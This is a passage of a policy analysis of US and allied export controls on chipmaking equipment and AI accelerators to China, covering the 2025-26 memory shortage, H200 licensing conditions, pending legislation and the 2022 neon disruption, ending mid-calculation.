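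The controls have probably already reduced the number of advanced chips in China and given Huawei a larger protected market, though the benefits of that market will take years to arrive. Which effect matters more depends on how fast Huawei can increase production. Its production is limited less by demand than by lack of access to the manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory that other US controls keep out of China.

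## Equipment controls and the memory shortage

Huawei can design an accelerator by itself, but the factory that makes it needs machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives domestic production as a reason to control machines as well as chips, since China could use it to get advanced chips it cannot buy. Machines also have a longer effect than chips, because a lithography scanner can print patterns on thousands of wafers a day for decades if it is maintained.

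Equipment controls also apply to memory factories in China, including three owned by Samsung and SK Hynix. When AI demand caused a worldwide memory shortage in late 2025, the United States was about to tighten the terms on which those three factories could import tools.

### What the machines do

The wavelength of a scanner's light limits how fine a pattern it can print on a wafer. The smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, is

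half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA,

where NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Engineers call this immersion lithography. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, and most have an NA of 0.33. The limits are then

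DUV immersion: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometres.

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so most of the argument over equipment controls since 2022 has been about immersion DUV scanners, which ASML and Japan's Nikon make. A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by splitting one layer over several DUV exposures. This takes more machine time, and each extra exposure could misalign the pattern and ruin the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC widely uses ASML's NXT:2000i-class immersion scanners on its 7-nanometre lines.

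Memory factories also depend on other tools. DRAM, which serves as a computer's working memory and is stacked in HBM, needs EUV for a few layers in its newest versions. NAND flash, which keeps data without power and is used in data-centre storage drives, gains capacity mainly by adding layers, so its makers rely heavily on machines that deposit thin films and etch deep, narrow holes through hundreds of layers.

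### The US rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for certain tools going to China, and for almost any item under its jurisdiction going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. Advanced chips were processors at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and NAND with at least 128 layers. The rule also restricted help from American citizens and residents, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from some Chinese plants.

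The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) received 43 comments on the rule. Many commenters objected that the United States had acted alone, which let Chinese factories buy similar tools elsewhere and encouraged foreign toolmakers to do without American parts. BIS replied that the security risk was too urgent for it to wait for an international agreement. In October 2023 it added more types of tool and extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all of Country Group D:5. Foreign goods bound for China usually escape US control if American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of their value, but BIS also abolished this threshold for one class of scanner, so a single American part could be enough to bring such a scanner under US control.

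By December 2024 BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology, so it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. The rule now covers specified foreign tools if they contain even one chip made with American equipment, and BIS presumes that every chip was. A toolmaker in Singapore or Malaysia may therefore need a US licence. Exporters in the Netherlands, Japan and some 30 other countries generally do not, because BIS expects their governments to impose their own controls.

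The same rule introduced a control on HBM. Without it, Huawei could have bought memory stacks from South Korea and mounted them beside its own processors. A stack needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A standard HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second, or about 7.4 per square millimetre, assuming an area of 110 square millimetres. Exporters had until 31 December 2024 to comply, so Chinese buyers had about four weeks to take final deliveries. HBM already joined to a processor falls under the chip thresholds instead, so Nvidia could sell the H20 with its HBM in China while Huawei could not buy the same memory separately.

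### Where the allies' rules differ

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began to require licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners. A year later it took over licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, describes this transfer based on ASML's disclosures. It opposes further legislation and cites the transfer as proof that negotiation works.

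The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have fairly similar rules on selling the most advanced tools, but they differ on support for factories that already have them. The United States restricts almost everything its companies and citizens might do for an advanced Chinese factory, while the Dutch and Japanese rules mostly restrict listed machines. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service equipment in Chinese factories where Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot.

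These machines need constant servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate tools and replace worn parts, and some experts believe that China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year without this staff. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers who do the work are Chinese, and a Chinese factory could hire them if the toolmakers had to leave.

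If servicing were banned, parts would be harder to replace than service staff. The laser in a DUV scanner, for example, wears out and usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of tool parts are common in the industry. Nobody outside the factories knows how many spares they hold. A ban would probably raise costs and reduce output before it stopped any production line.

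### The Korean factories in China

Samsung makes about 40 per cent of its NAND in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes 40 per cent of its DRAM in Wuxi and 30 per cent of its NAND in Dalian, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang's return lifts Korean chip shares*. These plants account for a large share of world supply. Korean companies have more than 70 per cent of the DRAM market, according to a US trade office finding cited in Lee (2026), *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* puts Samsung's share at 37.8 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves SK Hynix with roughly 32 per cent. If output were proportional to revenue, Wuxi would make about 13 per cent of the world's DRAM (0.40 × 32). Wuxi's share of DRAM revenue is probably lower, because SK Hynix makes its expensive HBM in South Korea.

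The 2022 rule would have cut these factories off from American tools, but BIS exempted them. In 2023 it gave them validated end-user status, a standing authorisation to import equipment without separate licences. The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it would close what it called a "Biden-era loophole", and it ended the authorisation at the end of the year. Both companies received annual licences for 2026 (Techzine, *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*). These licences limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrades or expansion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

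Upgrades, expansions and ordinary upkeep are hard to tell apart. Samsung is converting Xi'an from NAND with roughly 200 layers to a version with 286. Samsung says this adds no capacity, which may be true if capacity is measured in wafers. But if each layer holds the same amount of data, each wafer yields about 1.43 times as much memory (286 / 200). Xi'an makes 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND, so a full conversion could raise the company's total by about 17 per cent. SK Hynix is considering a similar change at Dalian, from 192 layers to 240 or more. Wang (2026) found in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, despite less predictable access to Western tools.

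They are also looking for alternatives. The Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that both have tested Chinese chipmaking tools priced 20 to 30 per cent below Western ones. A US control meant to hold back China's chip industry could therefore give Chinese toolmakers two very demanding customers.

Nobody had announced licences for 2027 by early December 2026. *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, described two negotiations over Dalian. One concerned a 2027 licence for the equipment needed to keep the plant running. The other concerned extra tools for an empty part of the factory. SK Hynix linked this second negotiation to a plan for its subsidiary Solidigm to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, partly funded by profits from an expanded Dalian plant.

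Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. The department neither approved the extra tools nor formally refused them, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler maintained that American equipment should not expand or upgrade Chinese capacity. On 4 December, New York officials said Solidigm had dropped the project. The licences for the extra tools had still not come through that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*. A weakening NAND market also contributed to the decision. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is burdening the companies whose investment it wants.

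### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The shortage began with demand from companies building AI data centres. They wanted HBM for accelerators, ordinary DRAM for the servers around them and NAND for storage, and memory makers moved their best production lines to meet this demand. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. A factory that moves 10 per cent of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore loses 10 per cent of its previous output and gains HBM equal to only about 3.3 per cent of it.

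Memory buyers had rarely seen contract prices rise so fast. The figures below come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) and *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), and in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

| Quarter | Change in ordinary DRAM price | Change in NAND price |
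|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45 to 50% | +33 to 38% |
| Q1 2026 (forecast) | +55 to 60% | +33 to 38% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10 to 15% | +15 to 20% |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | +5 to 10% | n/a |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | +3 to 8% | n/a |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 (forecast, each) | 0 to +5% | n/a |

The increases in the first two rows alone would more than double the price of DRAM in six months. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by Counterpoint, another research firm, that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4 per cent. These figures imply that the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69 / 1.04).

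World supply thus grew slightly, but some buyers received less than before. From late 2025, American cloud companies brought orders forward and secured a larger share of the growth in supply. Memory makers cut deliveries to PC manufacturers, some of which had to buy modules from intermediaries at higher prices. Phone makers' allotments were still tight in late 2026, although they were making fewer phones, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*.

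Long-term contracts reinforced this order of service. By October 2026 Samsung had signed them with 10 customers and was considering another 10, while SK Hynix had 14, some of whom wanted terms longer than the usual five years. Megaobzor reports that contractual price limits cover nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy. Those customers have some protection from further increases, while everyone else competes for the remaining supply. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent over two to three quarters. The contracts may explain this forecast. Such a fall in total output would be hard to reconcile with slowing price rises, but the supply available without a contract could well shrink that much.

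The shortage clearly made accelerators more expensive, but it may not have greatly reduced how many were made, because they were among the first products to get memory. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. Nvidia has announced that each Rubin accelerator will have 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM4. At those prices, the memory in each accelerator would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

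Higher prices also leave less money for everything else in a data centre. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, and that their total capital spending would rise by 98 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but spending on everything except memory would fall from 105 to 95 between those two years. TrendForce made this forecast in August, and NAND prices have since begun to fall, so spending on everything else may be reduced less than these figures suggest.

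### Did the controls make the shortage worse?

The loss of the Korean factories' standing authorisation cannot have started the shortage, because DRAM prices rose by almost half in the last quarter of 2025, when the authorisation was still in force. During 2026 the factories had licences to import at least some equipment, and nobody has published evidence that a lack of equipment reduced their output. A blocked expansion at Dalian could not have made much difference either, because the factory there makes NAND and equipment approved in autumn 2026 would have taken months to install. TrendForce expects NAND supply to exceed demand in 2027, after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders.

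The older controls are more likely to have contributed to the shortage. SK Hynix cannot install EUV machines in Wuxi, and an industry source told the Korea JoongAng Daily that DRAM made there has to go back to South Korea for any EUV step. Since 2022, US rules have also restricted tools for China's own memory makers, CXMT in DRAM and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in NAND. With unrestricted access, both would probably have built more capacity by 2026, and some of it would have eased the shortage, at least in China.

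However, a machine that China cannot buy may go to a factory elsewhere. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Aktiencheck's *ASML Aktie* (2026), so other customers could take the delivery slots that Chinese buyers lost. No one has measured the net effect. The controls may have reduced memory supply somewhat over four years, but the evidence for 2026 mainly shows added risk. Companies with a large part of their output in China had to plan decade-long investments when their permissions lasted only a year.

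### Stockpiled tools and Chinese suppliers

China responded to the controls by buying equipment while it could. Its purchases from ASML reached about €10.2 billion in 2024, or 36 per cent of the company's sales. ASML forecasts that China will account for about 20 per cent of its expected 2026 sales of €44 to 45 billion, or roughly €9 billion. China's share would nearly halve, but mostly because other customers are buying much more. Chinese factories have continued to add machines, and future controls on sales will not cover the machines they already have.

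China's progress in making its own chipmaking tools is uneven. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition equipment to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though the equipment may process fewer wafers per hour, and its makers could not quickly replace every foreign machine. Chinese lithography is much further behind. SMEE has an immersion scanner, the SSA/800-10W, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any factory uses it in production.

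CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker by revenue. High prices gave it money to expand, and the HBM control gives it a protected market in China for any HBM it can make. On 12 November 2026 Senator Tom Cotton urged the Commerce Department to put CXMT on the Entity List. Lee Joo-wan, a semiconductor analyst who used to work at SK Hynix, told the Korea JoongAng Daily that US sanctions have had little real effect and that more of them would speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. CXMT's growth supports his claim about self-sufficiency better than his claim that sanctions have had little effect, since CXMT still lacks the EUV machines its Korean rivals use.

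### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon force a decision on chipmaking tools from allied countries. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to any factory in China, except some that foreign companies already run. It would also name five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) and impose a presumption of denial on equipment, parts and technical support for all their factories. A future president could not lift these restrictions without Congress.

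The bill gives US officials a limited time to persuade allies to adopt equivalent rules. The Senate version allows 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, and the House version allows 240 days, according to Amuse on X. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to Dutch and Japanese tools through the foreign direct product rule, ending the exemption it gave those countries in 2024.

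On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports a late concession that would let companies such as ASML service restricted tools with US permission, where earlier drafts would have banned the work outright. Little would change in Chinese factories if the administration granted most applications, but leaving them undecided could achieve much of what the ban intended. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported accelerators.

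Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The exemption for existing foreign-owned factories would spare Samsung and SK Hynix the worst outcome, but they would still have to ask Washington each year for the tools to keep those factories running.

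## Selling chips to China only after American buyers are served

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator, the best chip of its Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS set out the terms in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Earlier chip controls depended mainly on the chip, the buyer and the use. The new rule also makes exports depend on whether American customers can get the chips they order, so the memory shortage affected what Nvidia could legally sell to China.

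### Which chips qualify

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits. It has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832, which is 6.7 times that of the H20. Its memory is larger and faster than the H100's and delivers 4,800 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also named, falls just below the TPP limit at about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

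Nvidia had responded to earlier thresholds by designing chips to fit under them. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this harder by limiting the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. It also capped sales to China at half of American sales of the same product, so a chip designed only for China would have a cap of zero.

### The tariff on chips passing through the United States

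The new policy covers only exports from the United States. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to ship chips bound for China through the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample of each batch. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips, but exempted those for use in the United States.

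*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that this detour may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the arrangement probably would not survive in court, but that Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to sue because they benefit from it. The same paper estimates that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion, which is 25% of the price of 900,000 chips at $30,000 each.

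The tariff also gives Nvidia a reason to favour American buyers. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to Chinese customers. It would therefore earn more by selling a chip to an American company at the same price. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supports the sales because they take revenue from Chinese chipmakers and help pay for American research, but argues that the fee undermines these benefits.

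### Working out the 50 per cent cap

The cap compares a model's total TPP shipped to China and Macau with the total shipped for use in the United States since the model went on sale there. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the comparison comes down to counting chips. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumes that 85 per cent went to American users, which gives

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000.

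The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* assumes that all two million went to American users and calculates a cap of about one million. CNAS also counts AMD's chip and puts the cap at the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. IAPS cites an estimate that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper chips a year, so the cap would allow imports equal to between one and a half and four years of domestic production.

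The cap on H200 exports to China rises by one chip for every two sold to American users. IAPS expected it to rise by about 150,000 a quarter at first, then level off as American buyers moved to newer chips. A shortage can slow this growth but cannot lower the cap, because past sales still count. If BIS had based the cap on annual sales instead, a year in which Americans bought 100,000 H200s would have allowed only 50,000 to go to China.

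The formula allows China the most chips when a model is ageing, because American sales have accumulated and American demand has shifted to newer chips. CFR warns that, by its calculations, China could buy 2.5 million of Nvidia's GB300s in 2027 if BIS applied the formula to Blackwell chips.

### Can an exporter promise "no delay"?

The rule's other supply conditions concern current production. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not cause "any delay" to existing or new American orders for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". For Nvidia, this includes orders for Blackwell and Rubin chips as well as the H200. The exporter must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This second promise is not limited to the exporter's own products, so it could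 also cover TSMC wafers that AMD or Google would have used.

An exporter can most easily promise to serve American buyers first when it is selling chips it has already made. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), a Reuters report, described a plan to fill the first Chinese orders with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock. If no American customer wanted those chips, selling them to China would not delay any American orders.

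The promises are much harder to make for new production. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026) reports that Nvidia restarted its H200 line for Chinese orders in March 2026. CNAS notes that the H200 uses the same TSMC four-nanometre process and advanced packaging as Blackwell. TSMC's chief executive had already described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they would make in 2026, and Micron could supply only half to two-thirds of what its core customers wanted.

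An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and a Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of the same generation. Two new H200s for China therefore use about as much scarce memory as one Blackwell Ultra, which American buyers are waiting for. Nvidia could plausibly argue that, over several years, Chinese orders pay for capacity that nobody would otherwise build, but the argument is weak when the suppliers have already sold the whole year's output.

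The rule does not define "normal lead times", and much depends on the definition. Suppose an American company used to wait 26 weeks for an order, and a shortage has doubled that to 52. Nvidia then accepts a Chinese order that uses some of the same memory, and quotes the American company 56 weeks. If 26 weeks is normal, the American order was already late and the Chinese sale delays it further. If the normal lead time is whatever Nvidia currently quotes, the chips arrive on schedule after 56 weeks and Nvidia can certify that there was no delay.

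BIS would struggle to check either claim. IAPS notes that BIS cannot see foundries' order books, and that foundries have no incentive to report how they divide their capacity. A delayed American customer might complain, but would have to connect the delay to a sale in China. CFR concludes that faithful enforcement would probably block most or all exports, while loose enforcement would do little to address the original security concerns. It adds that the Commerce Department could hardly prove that an exporter had knowingly made a false certification.

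### A control that can tighten by itself

Governments have long restricted exports to protect supply at home. In 1973, President Nixon embargoed soybeans when American prices rose sharply. The January 2026 rule adds this kind of protection to a security control on AI chips, so a supply shock can reduce what China may buy without any decision by BIS.

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 accelerators. American customers order 70, Chinese customers 20 and everyone else 20. Nvidia can fill the American orders and divide the other 30 among its foreign customers. If a fire at a packaging plant cuts output to 60, at least ten American orders will be late. Nvidia can no longer truthfully certify that new production for China delays no American orders, and those exports should stop.

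But the rule still lets Nvidia sell some of the 60 to Europe or Japan while Americans wait. It puts American buyers ahead of Chinese buyers only, whereas a compulsory priority order could put them ahead of everyone. The rule also doesn't protect other countries from losing chips to China, which CNAS criticises because Washington is also promoting AI exports to its allies.

The rule would probably restrict exports most in the first months of a shock, when delays are still judged against the usual waiting time. If the shortage lasted a year and BIS accepted the longer wait as normal, exporters could start certifying again even though supply had not recovered.

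The supply conditions do not apply to chips that need no licence. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits. Making these cards also uses foundry capacity and memory, but Nvidia does not have to certify that doing so won't delay American orders.

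### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had considered giving American buyers first claim on the chips. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed this in the GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains that this right of first refusal would have required any company seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another country of concern to offer them to American companies first. It could then have exported whatever those companies did not want, provided it was not offering the foreign buyer a better price. The bill covered even the H20. It also applied to sales to countries that hosted, or planned to host, an adversary's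 military or intelligence base.

A right of first refusal would have eased the verification problem, because American customers know better than BIS whether they want more chips. But it might also have let a company express interest just to keep chips away from a Chinese competitor. Much would have depended on how firm an offer the law required from buyers and how quickly they had to make it.

Supporters argued that every chip sold to China was one fewer for someone else. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that demand had far exceeded supply for everything TSMC had made for Nvidia since 2022. Nvidia replied that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition worldwide. It said the H20 was a different product from the chips it sold to Americans.

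Nvidia was probably right that few American buyers wanted finished H20s. In 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments. But each new H20 used wafers and memory that could have gone into a better chip, so Allen's argument is stronger for future production than for existing stock. Nvidia's argument is much weaker for the H200, which Americans had bought in large numbers.

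Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the bill with White House support. Congressional negotiators removed the bill from the final defence package. The January rule then borrowed heavily from the bill, in CFR's view, but let the seller judge whether American buyers had enough chips.

Banks raised the bill with Jensen Huang at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, after Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Huang replied that he did not know its details. Banks now backs the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. A House version passed committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and would let Congress block individual licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

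### What reached China

The United States granted its first H200 licence, for a small quantity, in February 2026. By mid-May it had cleared about ten firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Buyers had held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials reportedly feared that the chips had hidden vulnerabilities because they passed through the United States. That route let Washington collect its tariff on the chips, but it may also have discouraged sales.

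Beijing also wanted companies to use domestic accelerators, but these were scarce too. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each H200 purchase individually. CNA reported that officials told companies in July that they could receive limited numbers of H200s for training, but that officials wanted finished models to run mainly on Chinese processors.

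ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, and several other companies later received similar amounts. The limits and reported quantities narrow at each stage:

| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US cap, as estimated by CNAS | 850,000 |
| US licences by May 2026, if all ten firms bought the maximum reported by Engadget | 750,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to CNA | About 600,000 |
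| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 for each of several companies |

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. In the next quarter, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, though Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this may include chips other than the H200. At $30,000 each, the two quarters' sales would total at most about 110,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Either the sources overstated the stockpile or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sales to China.

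If the figure is right, the stored chips contain as much HBM as about 294,000 Blackwell Ultras (600,000 × 141 GB / 288 GB). Nvidia could not have made that many extra chips for Americans, because some of the H200s were older stock and the newer chip needs taller memory stacks. Still, a rule meant to protect American supply would have let a large amount of scarce memory sit in storage. Meanwhile, buyers in mainland China were paying more than six million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s on the unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

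Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China in November 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Colette Kress, its finance chief and at the time interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason. Huang had resigned days earlier, and one market analyst thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators about its compliance. On the same call, Kress described demand as "far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Such a shortage would make a no-delay promise harder to defend, but nobody has published evidence that the supply conditions caused the halt or led BIS to refuse a licence. BIS had cleared the ten firms when the main HBM suppliers had already sold their output for the year, which suggests that it read those conditions loosely. Until Nvidia stopped shipping, Beijing limited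 sales more tightly than BIS did.

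## Neon and the chip embargo on Russia in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, eight months before the first US controls on AI chips for China. The same day, Cryoin, a company in Odesa, stopped purifying neon, which chip factories use in their lasers, and BIS began restricting chip exports to Russia. Analysts warned that a neon shortage could cut chip production worldwide. Western governments hoped the export restrictions would reduce Russian weapons production by leaving Russia short of chips. Chipmakers kept producing chips and Russia kept building missiles, largely because both had stocks and found other suppliers.

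### Why Ukraine purified so much neon

A DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, in which an electric discharge briefly binds argon and fluorine atoms into pairs that emit ultraviolet light as they break apart. Neon acts as a buffer gas and makes up 90 to 98 per cent of the mixture, as Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues (2025) report in *Purer than pure*. The laser performs much worse with helium in place of neon, according to *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. EUV machines use hydrogen instead, but factories that own them still print most layers with DUV, so making even the best accelerators requires neon.

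Air is only 0.0018 per cent neon. Plants extract it by cooling air until the gases separate, which is profitable only at a very large scale. Roussilhe and colleagues cite a minimum output of 800 tonnes of oxygen a day. Steelworks need that much because they blow oxygen into molten iron. The Soviet Union equipped the oxygen plants at its steelworks to capture rare gases too.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukrainian companies specialised in purifying neon. The crude gas from a steelworks is only about half neon, and chipmakers need a purity above 99.999 per cent. Ingas, in Mariupol, purified crude neon from Russian steelworks, so the supply chain crossed what became a front line.

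### How large the loss was

The most widely repeated estimate is that Ingas and Cryoin accounted for 45 to 54 per cent of the world's semiconductor-grade neon. It comes from the Reuters report *Exclusive-Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips* (Alper, 2022) and is based on the companies' own figures and data from the research firm Techcet.

Ingas said it had made 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month and sold about three-quarters to the chip industry. Cryoin had made roughly 10,000 to 15,000. If all of Cryoin's neon also went to chipmakers, the two supplied 21,250 to 30,000 cubic metres a month. A cubic metre of neon weighs about 0.9 kilograms, which gives

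21,250 × 12 × 0.9 kg ≈ 230 tonnes a year

30,000 × 12 × 0.9 kg ≈ 324 tonnes a year.

Techcet estimated that chipmakers used 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, so the two companies' share would be about 43 to 60 per cent, close to the Reuters range.

Trade statistics suggest a smaller share. *A PE Model of Neon Exports from Ukraine* (DeCarlo, Goodman and Riker, 2022), by staff of the US International Trade Commission, reports that Ukraine exported 203,144 cubic metres of rare gases in 2021. Even if all of that was neon, it would weigh only 183 tonnes, or 34 per cent of what chipmakers used. Either the companies overstated their output or the customs data missed some of it.

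Other estimates of Ukraine's share range from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, partly because they measure different things. The Joint Research Centre cites one that puts Ukraine's share of the world's crude rare gases at 10 per cent. The think tank CSIS says in *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production* that Ukraine supplied 90 per cent of the chip-grade neon used in the United States. South Korea relied much less on Ukraine. In 2021 it bought 23 per cent of its imported neon from Ukraine and 60 per cent from China, according to the semiconductor site Abachy.

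### What happened to prices

Neon was already expensive when the war began. China had suspended production at some steelworks from September 2021 to reduce pollution before the Beijing Winter Olympics, and the suspension also cut its neon output. Alper reports that the Chinese price rose from 400 yuan per cubic metre in October 2021 to more than 1,600 in late February 2022.

By 11 March Ingas had closed too, with Mariupol under siege. South Korea's average import price for neon rose from $122,000 a tonne in January to $1.3 million in April, according to The Asia Business Daily's report of customs data, and to $2.9 million in June, 24 times the January level.

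Lost supply alone does not easily explain such a rise. DeCarlo and colleagues built a model in which chipmakers buy the same amount of neon at any price, and producers outside Ukraine raise their supply by about 0.49 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in price. If Ukraine has half the market and loses a share d of its exports, the others must multiply their supply by 1 + d, so the price is multiplied by

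(1 + d)^(1/0.49).

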